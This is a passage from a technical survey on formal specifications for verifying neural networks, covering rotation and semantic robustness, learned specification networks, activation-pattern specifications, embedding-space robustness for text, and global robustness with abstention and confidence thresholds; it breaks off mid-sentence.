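where $T_\theta$ rotates a picture by the angle θ. For each pixel of the new picture, $T_\theta$ computes the point it came from in the old one. That point usually lies between four pixels, so the new pixel gets a weighted average of their values.

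The set has only one parameter, so the rotated pictures form a curve in the space of pixel values. A row of three pixels shows why such a curve is awkward to verify. Take the row (1, 0, 0), one white pixel followed by two black ones, and shift it to the right by $t$ pixels, mixing neighbours in proportion when $t$ is a fraction:

$$(1-t,\; t,\; 0) \;\text{ for } 0 \le t \le 1, \qquad (0,\; 2-t,\; t-1) \;\text{ for } 1 \le t \le 2.$$

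The path runs straight from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then turns and continues to (0, 0, 1). The midpoint between its ends is (½, 0, ½), an image of two grey pixels with a black one between them, which no shift produces. For rotations, the path also curves between its corners, because the source point depends on the sine and cosine of the angle.

Verifiers work best with boxes and other convex shapes, and the smallest box around this path is the whole cube, including the all-white row. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a tighter enclosure. They bound each pixel from both sides by linear functions of the parameter:

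$$a_i\theta + b_i \;\le\; T_\theta(x^*)_i \;\le\; c_i\theta + d_i.$$

A linear program first fits the bounds at sampled parameter values. For the middle pixel of the row, samples at $t$ = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 have the values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which suggests an upper bound of 0.5. But the pixel reaches 1 at $t = 1$, so a second step must find the largest violation between the samples and raise the bound by that amount. With the first pixel at most $1 - t/2$ and the third at most $t/2$, the enclosure excludes the all-white row, which would need $t = 0$ and $t = 2$ at once. Splitting the range at $t = 1$ makes the enclosure of this row exact, though for rotations splitting only reduces the error.

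*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020) instead places the transformation in front of the network as extra layers. The combined network takes the parameter as its input, so an ordinary verifier can check an interval of parameter values. For the row, two ReLUs are enough. With $u = \max(0, 1-t)$ and $v = \max(0, t-1)$, the shifted row is $(u,\, 1-u-v,\, v)$. The same construction covers changes in brightness, contrast and hue.

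With one parameter, even testing can give a guarantee. The margin at a tested angle, together with a known Lipschitz constant, again guarantees robustness over a range of neighbouring angles, so finitely many tests can cover the whole interval. In 784 dimensions, this would take too many tests to be practical.

The property is only as good as $T_\theta$. A camera that tilts by 10 degrees records new scenery in the corners of its picture, where a program that rotates the old picture has to invent something, usually black. Camera noise matters as well. The curve has no thickness, so a real photograph of the tilted scene will practically never lie on it. One remedy is to add a small ball around every point:

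$$\forall \theta, \delta.\;\; |\theta| \le 10^\circ \land \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(T_\theta(x^*) + \delta)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x^*)).$$

Seshia and colleagues describe a related idea, semantic invariance, in their survey of specifications. It divides the input space into groups of equivalent inputs and requires the network to give the same answer within each group. Their example is a car detector that should ignore where the car is in the picture and how large it appears. Equivalence is a strong assumption because it is transitive. If every digit is equivalent to itself rotated by 10 degrees, eighteen rotations make a 6 equivalent to a 9. The formula with a fixed $x^*$ and a limited range avoids this problem.

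### Pictures drawn from a scene description

No formula applied to a finished photograph can reveal the far side of a car. A renderer can, because it computes the picture from a description of the scene: the positions of cars and pedestrians, the road, the weather. Let $s$ be such a description and $R(s)$ the picture. Seshia and colleagues define semantic robustness, in slightly shortened form, as

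$$\forall s, s'.\;\; s \approx_S s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s')).$$

The symbol $\approx_S$ means that two scenes are similar, and $\approx$ means that two outputs are similar. Seshia and colleagues deliberately leave both relations unspecified. An engineer who defines them can measure some differences in metres or degrees, but there is no obvious way to measure how far a red car is from a blue one.

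Girard-Satabin and colleagues use the scene description for more than comparison. Their driving network had two blanks in its specification, one for the realistic pictures and one for the correct behaviour. CAMUS fills both with a simulator:

$$\forall s \in \mathcal{S}.\;\; \Phi(s,\, f(R(s))).$$

The realistic pictures are now defined as those the simulator can draw. The requirement $\Phi$ may refer to $s$, which lists the pedestrians and their positions, so nobody has to extract them from the pixels. A pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its input calls for one, which removes the circularity that made the earlier attempt at a definition fail.

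They also propose to split the driving network into a perception part $p$, which recovers the scene from the picture, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. The property for perception is

$$\forall s \in \mathcal{S}.\;\; \|s - p(R(s))\| \le \varepsilon.$$

One proof about perception could then serve in every country, while the proof about reasoning would change with the traffic rules. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that different scenes may produce the same picture without harming this property, but this is true only if the scenes are within 2ε of each other. If a truck hides a pedestrian, the picture is the same wherever he stands behind it, and no single answer is close to all his possible positions. One can reduce the problem by asking only for the parameters that matter, but the hidden pedestrian's position may be one of them.

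Girard-Satabin and colleagues use an example with black-and white pictures in which single white pixels represent obstacles. The network must order a change of direction exactly when at least one obstacle is in the lower half. They claim a proof in the abstract of their 2019 paper but postpone the experimental results to a later version. The task doesn't require a network, since adding up the pixels in the lower half solves it. For a realistic simulator, the verifier would need the renderer as a formula with thousands or perhaps millions of variables, which they leave to future work.

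A proof of this kind would cover every scene the simulator can generate, including ones nobody thought of testing, but not real street scenes. If the simulator draws all pedestrians with the same few textures, a network can satisfy the property by recognising those textures. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore require simulated pictures to be realistic and to cover sufficiently diverse situations, but they have no formula for either requirement.

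### Learning the changes from examples

Where no renderer exists, one can train a model to produce the changes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs of pictures that show the same thing, such as a room under two different lights. From these they train a generator $g$ that takes a picture $x^*$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and returns a changed picture. The perturbation set is

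$$\{\, g(z, x^*) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

This property also uses a ball, but the ball now contains values of $z$. Two pictures that differ only in lighting can be close in $z$ but far apart in pixels.

The generator can fail in two ways. If it cannot reproduce some real change of lighting, the proof does not cover that change. If some $z$ turns a chair into a table, the property requires the network to label the table as a chair. The first failure is easier to measure, because one can check how closely $g$ reproduces pairs held out of training. To find the second, someone has to look at the generated pictures, and there are too many to check them all.

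### A second network inside the property

Xie and colleagues put a trained network in place of the missing predicate itself. Let $f$ control a car and let $g$ be a network trained only to detect stop signs, which they call a specification network. Then

$$\forall x.\;\; g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

If both are ReLU networks, the verifier can treat them as one larger network with a shared input. Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to the verifier Marabou. (As printed, their main theorem has the property hold when a counterexample exists, instead of when none does.)

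The experiments tested three properties on MNIST digits and on traffic signs reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, using very small networks with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 units. Varying the networks and parameters gave 2,200 verification tasks.

1. If $g$ detects class $c$, then $f$ answers $c$. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied this. On MNIST the verifier found a counterexample every time, except for one task that ran out of time.
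2. If the picture looks like the training data and $f$ answers $c$, then $f$ is confident. Here $g$ is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and a picture counts as typical if $g$ reproduces it closely. Every network failed.
3. Two networks trained for the same task give nearly the same outputs. Every pair failed.

The success on traffic signs is hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues suspect that low resolution explains it. But the first property also holds if the specification network never answers "yes", and they do not report how accurate their specification networks were. Before trusting such a proof, one can use the verifier to find an input with $g(x) = \text{yes}$ and look at it.

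The autoencoder did improve the counterexamples. Without it, the counterexamples were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that resembled a digit. The two they show from the search with the autoencoder look like handwriting. These are more useful to a developer, who can learn little from misread noise.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to a much larger network. It came from the car maker Audi and computes the next point on the road that the car should steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. "Bends to the right" has no formula over pixels, so they trained a small network $h$ to recognise it. To keep the proof manageable, $h$ reads the values in one of the last layers of Audi's network instead of the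 picture. Let $a(x)$ be those values and $b$ the remaining layers, so that $f(x) = b(a(x))$. The property to verify is

$$\forall n \in S.\;\; h(n) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; b(n) \neq \text{far left}.$$

The millions of units before that layer no longer appear. $S$ is a simple shape around all the layer values that occurred in the training data. If one unit ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in that data, the proof assumes that it stays in that range, and a monitor in the car has to raise a warning if it leaves. Simple ranges were often too coarse, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the differences between neighbouring units.

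With these assumptions they could prove the property about the far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. For some other concepts, such as vehicles in the adjacent lane, $h$ was hardly more accurate than random guessing. Their explanation is that a network that only has to find the next steering point discards information about other vehicles before its last layers.

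### Regions from the network's own activations

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) do not need a second network. They observe that robustness in ε-balls around training pictures guarantees little about new pictures. The largest ε in the MNIST tasks of the 2021 verifier competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST digits with the same label are much farther apart than that. Even a proof of robustness around every training digit would cover none of the test digits.

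Pictures of the same digit do tend to switch the same ReLUs on and off. Here an activation pattern need not fix every unit. It consists of a set $A$ of units that must be on and a set $D$ of units that must be off. To find the pattern of a digit, Geng and colleagues count how often each unit is on for the training pictures of that digit. A unit goes into $A$ if it is on for at least a share δ of them, and into $D$ if it is on for at most $1 - \delta$. The property is then

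$$\forall x.\;\; x \text{ follows the pattern of digit } i \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = i.$$

Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, so fewer pictures follow it. These are the figures for two digits in the MNIST test set:

| δ | Share of 1s that follow the pattern for 1 | Other digits that follow it | Share of 8s that follow the pattern for 8 | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
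| 1.00 | 99% | 8 | 97% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 0 | 71% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 11% | 0 | 5% | 0 |

The share falls quickly because a picture has to meet the conditions on all the listed units, and each condition can exclude up to $1 - \delta$ of the training pictures.

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every input with the pattern for 1 gets the label 1, without restricting the inputs to an ε-ball. This pattern covers 84% of the test pictures of 1, a figure that the abstract gives for MNIST as a whole. The patterns for the other digits cover between 71% and 82% of their test pictures. For the same δ, Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. With δ = 1, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits. The network gives that input only one label, so for at least one of the two digits, following the pattern doesn't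 guarantee the label.

Geng and colleagues obtained further proofs by combining a pattern with a ball, so that the property covers only inputs in the ball that also follow the pattern. They used seven MNIST images known not to be robust. With the pattern for δ = 0.99, the property held for all seven at ε = 0.05 and for six at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10 photographs, with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.12, it held for three of seven, but the verifier checked only one wrong label per image.

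The ball still contains the adversarial examples, but the pattern excludes them. The result is best read as a certificate for individual predictions. It guarantees that the network assigns the proved label to any input that follows the pattern, but gives no guarantee for other inputs.

Geng and colleagues go too far in calling the verified pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. The pattern comes from the network, so a 7 that the network processes like a 1 can also follow it, and nobody knows how many meaningless pictures do. If the pattern were defined by the output alone, as "the score for 1 is the highest", the property would be true of every network, and the pattern would cover every 1 that the network recognises. Only the comparison with labelled pictures connects such a pattern to handwriting, and that comparison is a test on a finite sample.

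In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for patterns with as few units as possible. The basic method drops one unit at a time and leaves it out if Marabou can still prove the property. For one ACAS Xu network in a head-on encounter, balls around three reference inputs covered 4.2% of the region where the advice is a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.4%, and removing unnecessary units raised this to 32.4%.

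### Rules extracted from data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates specifications from labelled data alone. It trains a decision tree, which divides the input space into boxes, and turns each box into a rule that inputs in the box must produce an output in a given range. The paper compares these rules with human-written ones for predicting the speed of a mobile connection from its last four values. Under the human-written rules, for example, the series 0, 2, 4, 6 should continue with 8.

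The human rules covered 39% of the test cases, by the paper's measure, and were right in 90% of those. The rules from the tree covered nearly all cases and were right in 72%. A grid of equal boxes did slightly better than the tree on this task, by the combined score that Jin and colleagues use.

For a radio task with 4,096 inputs, people could not write rules. The tree's rules were right in only 43% of cases, yet all of them passed a statistical check of their accuracy. This was possible because Jin and colleagues count an error only if an input lies in the box and has the wrong output, and then divide the number of errors by the total number of inputs. A box that contains one input in 10,000 is therefore at least 99.99% accurate, even if it is wrong about every input inside it.

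Such rules can still help find mistakes. One rule revealed that a small network predicted a sharp drop after a steady rise. But these rules describe only what the data contain, while a person writing a rule can also specify what should happen in cases where the data are wrong or missing.

### Errors in the learned specification

One objection to all these methods is that they check one fallible network against another. If $g$ misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, the property does not require $f$ to brake there. The specification network $g$ can also have adversarial examples, and nobody has a specification to check it against.

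Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. This helps, but adversarial examples often mislead networks other than the one they were built against. Cheng and colleagues instead let both networks share almost all their layers, which allows the proof to scale to a large network. But if those layers represent a right-hand bend as a straight road, $h$ will probably not recognise the bend either, and the property will not apply in the case where the steering is wrong.

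A second reply is to measure the errors. Cheng and colleagues first assume that $h$ is right on every possible input. They then replace this assumption with γ, the probability that a picture shows a right-hand bend and $h$ misses it. The proof then holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided that $f$ also behaves correctly on the training pictures that $h$ misses. If 10% of pictures show such a bend and $h$ misses one bend in twenty, γ is 0.005, so the guarantee is 99.5% over all pictures but only 95% over pictures that show the bend.

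The stop-sign property also has a simple consequence that makes the objection less damaging. Once it is proved, $f$ can fail to brake at a stop sign only where $g$ misses the sign, so

$$\mathbb{P}(f \text{ misses a sign}) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(g \text{ misses a sign}).$$

The proof transfers the reliability of $g$ to $f$, but one still has to test $g$ to establish its reliability, and one could have tested $f$ directly. The advantage is that a regulator could test one specification network very thoroughly, and each manufacturer could then verify its own network against it. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies supply such networks. However, the inequality limits only missed signs, so a car that brakes all the time also satisfies the property.

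Finding bugs is the least controversial use of learned specifications. A counterexample is a picture on which the two networks disagree, and a person can look at it and decide which network is wrong.

### Specifying the whole vehicle

The requirement that matters for a car concerns distances, which engineers can define without mentioning pixels. For an automatic emergency brake, Seshia and colleagues write

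$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[\,\text{AV moving} \Rightarrow \mathrm{dist}(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta\,\big].$$

This is a formula of signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. The operator **G** means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and Δ is the minimum safe distance to other objects. The formula is exact but still needs care, because a car that never moves satisfies it, and a blameless car can violate it when another driver comes too close from behind.

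The formula does not specify the network's correct output for a given picture. Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. With Δ = 5 metres, it must start braking at least 30 metres before an obstacle. If the camera can see the obstacle from 60 metres away and takes ten pictures per second, the network has about fifteen pictures in which to detect it. At half the speed, it has about 48. One detection is enough if the controller brakes at once and keeps braking. If the controller waits for three detections in a row to avoid false alarms, the network must detect the obstacle more reliably. The acceptable errors therefore depend on the speed, the brakes and the controller, and most of them concern sequences of pictures. Requiring a correct output for every picture would count harmless errors as failures and bring back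 the problem of defining a correct output.

Seshia and colleagues derive constraints on the network's inputs from the requirement on the vehicle. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, and say explicitly that the constraints are not a specification of the network.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this kind of search. The user describes possible scenes in the Scenic programming language, and a simulator runs them while a monitor checks a temporal formula. In one case, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The search varied the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It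 revealed that the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

Checking ε-balls around photographs of the scene would not have led anyone to test this change of colour. But the toolkit treats the simulator as a black box and samples from it, so it can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. A natural next step would be to state the discovery as a property of the network alone: for every colour of the vehicle, the estimated distance to the cones is off by at most one metre. This property is a case of semantic robustness with a renderer, limited to a parameter known to matter.

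### Sentences and embedding vectors

Text can't be changed by small amounts in the way pixel values can, since replacing one letter can turn "now" into "not". For a network that classifies film reviews, a natural robustness property is that replacing words with synonyms must not change the answer. The set of perturbations is then finite. If each of ten words has five permitted forms, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, versions of the sentence, and a program can try them all. With thirty words there are about $9 \times 10^{20}$ versions, which is too many to try individually.

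Researchers often move the property to a continuous space instead. Language networks first convert each word into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the rest of the network only sees these numbers. One can therefore draw a ball or box around the embeddings of a sentence and use the same verifiers as for images. With $e(w)$ for the embedding of the word $w$, the property for a sentence $w_1 \dots w_k$ is

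$$\forall v_1, \dots, v_k.\;\; \|v_i - e(w_i)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(v_1, \dots, v_k)) = \mathrm{class}(f(e(w_1), \dots, e(w_k))).$$

Almost all the points in these boxes match no word. Digital pictures have the same problem in a milder form, because rounding a point in the box gives a valid picture close by. If ε is small, the box around "good" contains no other word, and the proof covers a single sentence. If ε is large enough to include synonyms, the box may also include opposites, because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences. Suppose each word is represented by only two numbers, with "good" at (0.80, 0.30), "great" at (0.90, 0.60) and "bad" at (0.85, 0.40). The smallest box around "good" and "great" contains "bad", so the property requires the network to treat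 a bad film like a good one.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study this problem for embeddings of whole sentences. One of their tasks is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. They enclose the embeddings of many rewrites of a sentence in a box instead of a ball. They then check how many new rewrites fall into the box and whether sentences with a different meaning do too. The second check matters because a verifier cannot make it. Their proofs concern a small classifier that receives the embedding and do not cover the much larger network that computes it.

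For large language models, which return text, the postcondition is also difficult to state. "The answer must be the same" is too strict, because two good answers can share hardly any words, and judging whether they mean the same thing usually requires another model. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces "for all" with a probability. The method draws random sets of prompts, each containing prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, checks the answers for bias and bounds how often the model would pass. If, say, 50 independently drawn sets all pass, one can claim with 95% confidence that at least 94% of sets drawn in the same way would pass. This works for models far too large for any exact verifier, but the result depends on the choice of prompts and on the program that detects bias, and it allows for failures that a determined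 user could look for.

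## Extending the property from one input to all inputs

Local robustness concerns a single input, but nobody deploys a network for a single picture. Researchers usually bridge the gap with a data set. They take test pictures $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, run a verifier on the ε-ball around each one and report the share of balls for which it finds a proof. Casadio and colleagues did this with 200 pictures per data set, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats ε-balls in groups instead of one at a time. If every picture passes, the proofs together establish

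$$\forall i.\; \forall x.\;\; \|x - x^{(i)}\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x^{(i)})).$$

This formula does not constrain the network's output for any input outside the $N$ balls. For MNIST images with ε = 0.1, a ball is at most 0.2 wide in each of the 784 dimensions, so it fills at most $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$, of the space of possible images. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) object that such specifications cover the input space only sparsely and guarantee nothing for inputs that are not close to known ones.

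The problem is less severe than the volume suggests, because almost all possible images are noise that no camera will record. But Geng and colleagues observed that new pictures of digits also tend to fall outside balls of the usual size.

The reported share is more useful as a statistical estimate. If the test pictures are a random sample of those the network will receive, the share estimates the probability that a new picture has a provably robust ball. For 34% of 200 pictures, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The estimate does not identify which new pictures are robust, so the verifier would have to run on each one as it arrives to find out.

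### The data manifold

Ideally the property would cover the set $M$ of all inputs that the network will receive in use. Researchers call this set the data manifold. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent, and the name reflects an expectation that realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For example, the rotations of one digit form a curve. Varying the pen thickness as well produces a surface, and varying the slant adds a third dimension.

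Nobody has a formula for $M$, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues left the same gap in the specification of their driving network. A union of ε-balls around examples can stand in for $M$, but it is too large in some directions and too small in others. It is too large because each ball extends in all 784 directions, so nearly every point in it is a digit with added noise. This does little harm while ε is small, and it is partly intended, since adversarial examples lie there too.

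The gaps between the balls are harder to close. Suppose the realistic pictures formed a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A ball with ε = 0.05 covers a length of 0.1 along each side, so covering the cube would take $10^{10}$ balls, and every further dimension would multiply that number by ten. Larger balls would reduce the number needed, but they soon contain pictures that people label differently.

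### The same answer for every nearby pair

One can avoid both the examples and the manifold by letting the centre of the ball vary too:

$$\forall x, x'.\;\; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x')).$$

Requiring robustness at every input gives the naive form of global robustness. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider it too strong for practical use because most real-world networks are likely to violate it. If the inputs fill a box, only a network that gives every input the same answer satisfies it.

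To see why, take any two inputs $a$ and $b$ in the box, choose a whole number $n \ge \|b - a\|/\varepsilon$ and walk from one to the other in $n$ equal steps:

$$x_k = a + \tfrac{k}{n}(b - a), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n.$$

Each step has length $\|b-a\|/n \le \varepsilon$, so the property requires $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$ to have the same class. Applying this at every step from $x_0 = a$ to $x_n = b$ gives $\mathrm{class}(f(a)) = \mathrm{class}(f(b))$. For images under the largest-change distance with ε = 0.1, ten steps are always enough, because no pixel has to change by more than 1. A network with this property that classifies one image as "ostrich" must therefore classify every image as "ostrich".

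The proof works for every connected input space, even if the straight line between $a$ and $b$ leaves it. Let $R$ be the set of inputs reachable from $a$ in steps of at most ε. Every input within ε of $R$ is also in $R$, because one more step reaches it. If any inputs were outside $R$, there would be a gap between them and $R$. A connected space has no such gap, so $R$ contains every input, including $b$. Digital images have gaps between them, but the chain fails only if ε is below 1/255, and then the property holds trivially for 8-bit images because no two different images are within ε of each other.

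The property can be satisfied if the inputs are restricted to $M$ and the classes in $M$ lie more than ε apart, because then no chain leads from one class to another. The measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that such gaps exist between the MNIST digits people happened to write. But gradually closing the top of a 4 produces a series of plausible pictures that ends in a 9, so the gaps may not exist in $M$ itself.

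Categorical inputs, such as a person's type of employment, have no values in between, so they leave gaps in the input space. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fairness verifiers that compare only inputs with the same categorical values. The class may then change only when a categorical value changes, so the method does not work for images, which have no categorical inputs.

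Another way to avoid the contradiction is to require only that the scores change by at most δ between neighbouring inputs, regardless of the class. With ε = 0.1, a chain of ten steps connects any two images, so no score can vary by more than 10δ over the whole input space. The class can still change between neighbouring inputs wherever two scores are nearly equal.

### An extra output for "not robust here"

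A classifier with several classes needs boundaries, and inputs near a boundary cannot be robust. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, therefore let the network decline to answer there. Their classifier $F$ returns either a class or the symbol ⊥, which means "not robust here", and the property becomes

$$\forall x, x'.\;\; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = \bot \;\lor\; F(x') = \bot \;\lor\; F(x) = F(x').$$

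The network must now abstain on a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. A chain from one class to the other has to pass through this strip, so it no longer produces a contradiction.

Leino and colleagues build such a classifier from an ordinary network $f$. Let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score $f_i$, let $j$ be the winning class at $x$, and let $r$ be a radius. The network gets an additional score

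$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\,\big(f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,r\big).$$

Within distance $r$ of $x$, the score of the top class $j$ can fall by at most $K_j r$, and the score of any other class $i$ can rise by at most $K_i r$. If the top class's score at $x$ exceeds $f_\bot(x)$, no other class can score higher anywhere in the ball, so $f$ is locally robust at $x$ with radius $r$. Otherwise the network abstains.

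Choosing $r = \varepsilon/2$ is enough for global robustness at distance $\varepsilon$. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart and the network returns a class for both. Their midpoint lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of each, so it has the same class as both, and $x$ and $x'$ therefore have the same class.

The network with two inputs and the scores

$$f_A = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_B = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

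shows how much this costs. Under the largest-change distance, each score has the Lipschitz constant 2. With ε = 0.1 and $r = 0.05$, the losing score is 0, and the extra score is $(2+2) \cdot 0.05 = 0.2$. The network therefore abstains wherever $|x_1 - x_2| \le 0.2$. This strip covers

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$$

of the unit square. Like the rule that divides the margin by $2L$, this formula is cautious. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores. Here the difference is $x_1 - x_2$ and its constant is 2, so the extra score is only 0.1, and the strip $|x_1 - x_2| \le 0.1$ covers

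$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%.$$

This narrower strip suffices. If the network answers A at one input and B at another, $x_1 - x_2$ is above 0.1 at the first and below −0.1 at the second, so the two values differ by more than 0.2. Changing each coordinate by at most 0.1 changes $x_1 - x_2$ by at most 0.2, so the two inputs must be more than 0.1 apart. The strip cannot be any narrower, because the inputs (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) lie on its two edges and are exactly 0.1 apart, so the network has to abstain on at least one of them.

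Whether 19% is a large loss depends on where the real inputs lie. Leino and colleagues count ⊥ as a wrong answer during training, which they hope will push the strip off the data manifold, so that the network abstains only on inputs it will never receive. A classifier that always abstains is globally robust for every ε, so they report the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly without abstaining. On MNIST this share was 63% for balls with a Euclidean radius of 1.58, large enough to include pictures in which two pixels have turned from black to white.

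The guarantee holds only if the $K_i$ are upper bounds. Leino and colleagues multiply bounds for the individual layers, which they compute with the power method. This method approaches the correct value from below, so if it stops early, the bound is too small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certifiers for such networks could be exploited in some circumstances, and wrote a replacement whose code they proved correct.

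Abstaining also leaves some inputs for something else to handle. The chain argument still applies if ⊥ is counted as an ordinary class, so there are always inputs where a tiny change turns an answer into ⊥. A mail-sorting machine can pass such a letter to a clerk, but a car approaching a pedestrian has no one to hand the decision to. An attacker who cannot make the network classify the pedestrian as a lamp post may be satisfied with making it abstain.

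### Exempting low-confidence inputs

Athavale and colleagues leave the network as it is and weaken the property instead. Let $\mathrm{conf}(f(x))$ be the highest of the probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. Their 2024 definition requires a stable class only around inputs with a confidence above a threshold κ:

$$\forall x, x'.\;\; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \,\land\, \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x')).$$

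Requiring robustness only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold can work because two classes tie for the highest probability at a decision boundary, and two equal probabilities cannot both exceed ½. Any threshold of ½ or more therefore exempts the boundary. How far the exemption extends on either side depends on how quickly confidence rises away from the boundary.

In the network with two inputs, the confidence is

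$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|x_1 - x_2|}}.$$

For ε = 0.1, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ can change by up to 0.2, so the class cannot change wherever the difference is larger than 0.2 in absolute value. A difference of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.55 (rounded up slightly), so the property holds for κ = 0.55. It exempts the same 36% of the square as the cautious version of the abstaining network.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found this definition too strict in practice and proposed a symmetric one, which applies only when the network's confidence is above κ on both inputs. Suppose a network recognises a dog with 95% confidence, and a small change to the input makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. For κ = 0.8, the older definition counts this as a failure and the symmetric one does not. They argue that a system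 which rejects answers below 80% confidence would never act on the answer "cat".

The symmetric property is equivalent to that of Leino and colleagues if we replace every answer with a confidence of at most κ by ⊥. For the network with two inputs, the threshold drops to 0.525 and the exempt strip shrinks to 19%. The symmetric definition is therefore meaningful only if the deployed system rejects low-confidence answers. If the system acts on an answer such as "cat" with 60% confidence, the proof does not cover the cases that matter.

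Like strong classification robustness, both versions depend on the scale of the scores. If the scores in the example are multiplied by 10, the older definition needs κ = 0.88 instead of 0.55. A high threshold can also make the property vacuously true. The original network's highest confidence is 0.73, at (1, 0), so for κ = 0.9 no input qualifies and both properties are true for every ε. A proof should therefore come with the share of realistic inputs whose confidence is above the threshold.

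At the other end, if there are only two classes, a threshold of exactly 0.5 exempts only ties. The chain argument then applies again, so only a network whose class does not depend on its continuous inputs can pass. Some of the proofs reported in 2024 may therefore be less informative than they seem. On a network that rates credit applicants, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. For three other networks, they report proofs for all confidences above 0.5. One of these predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam and is right in 94% of cases. But if nearly all students pass, a network that always predicts a pass would be about as accurate, and it would also be perfectly robust.

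### Two copies of the network

A counterexample to local robustness is a single input $x$. The class at $x^*$ is known in advance, so one run of the network on $x$ shows whether the class has changed. Global robustness has no fixed reference input. If the network assigns class A to $x$ and class B to $x'$, only the two results together can violate the property. Computer scientists call a property that compares several runs a hyperproperty. Global robustness is a 2-safety property because two runs are enough to refute it. Some definitions of confidentiality for ordinary programs are also 2-safety properties.

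Verifiers are built for single runs, but a standard construction called self-composition lets them handle pairs. One places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network:

$$g(x, x') = (f(x), f(x')).$$

A single run of $g$ evaluates $f$ on both $x$ and $x'$. The condition that $x$ and $x'$ are close becomes a condition on the input of $g$, and the comparison of their classes becomes a condition on its output. For MNIST, $g$ has 1,568 inputs and 20 outputs.

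The doubling makes verification harder because it raises the maximum number of activation patterns from $2^k$ to $4^k$. The size of the input region is usually a bigger problem. Many ReLUs stay on or off throughout a small ball, but hardly any do when $x$ ranges over the whole input space.

Closeness is also an awkward precondition for a verifier that accepts only boxes, because a box allows each input to vary independently of the others. Boetius and Leue solve this with an auxiliary network that generates the pairs. It receives an input $x$ from $[0,1]^n$ and a change $t$ from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n$, which together do form a box, and returns

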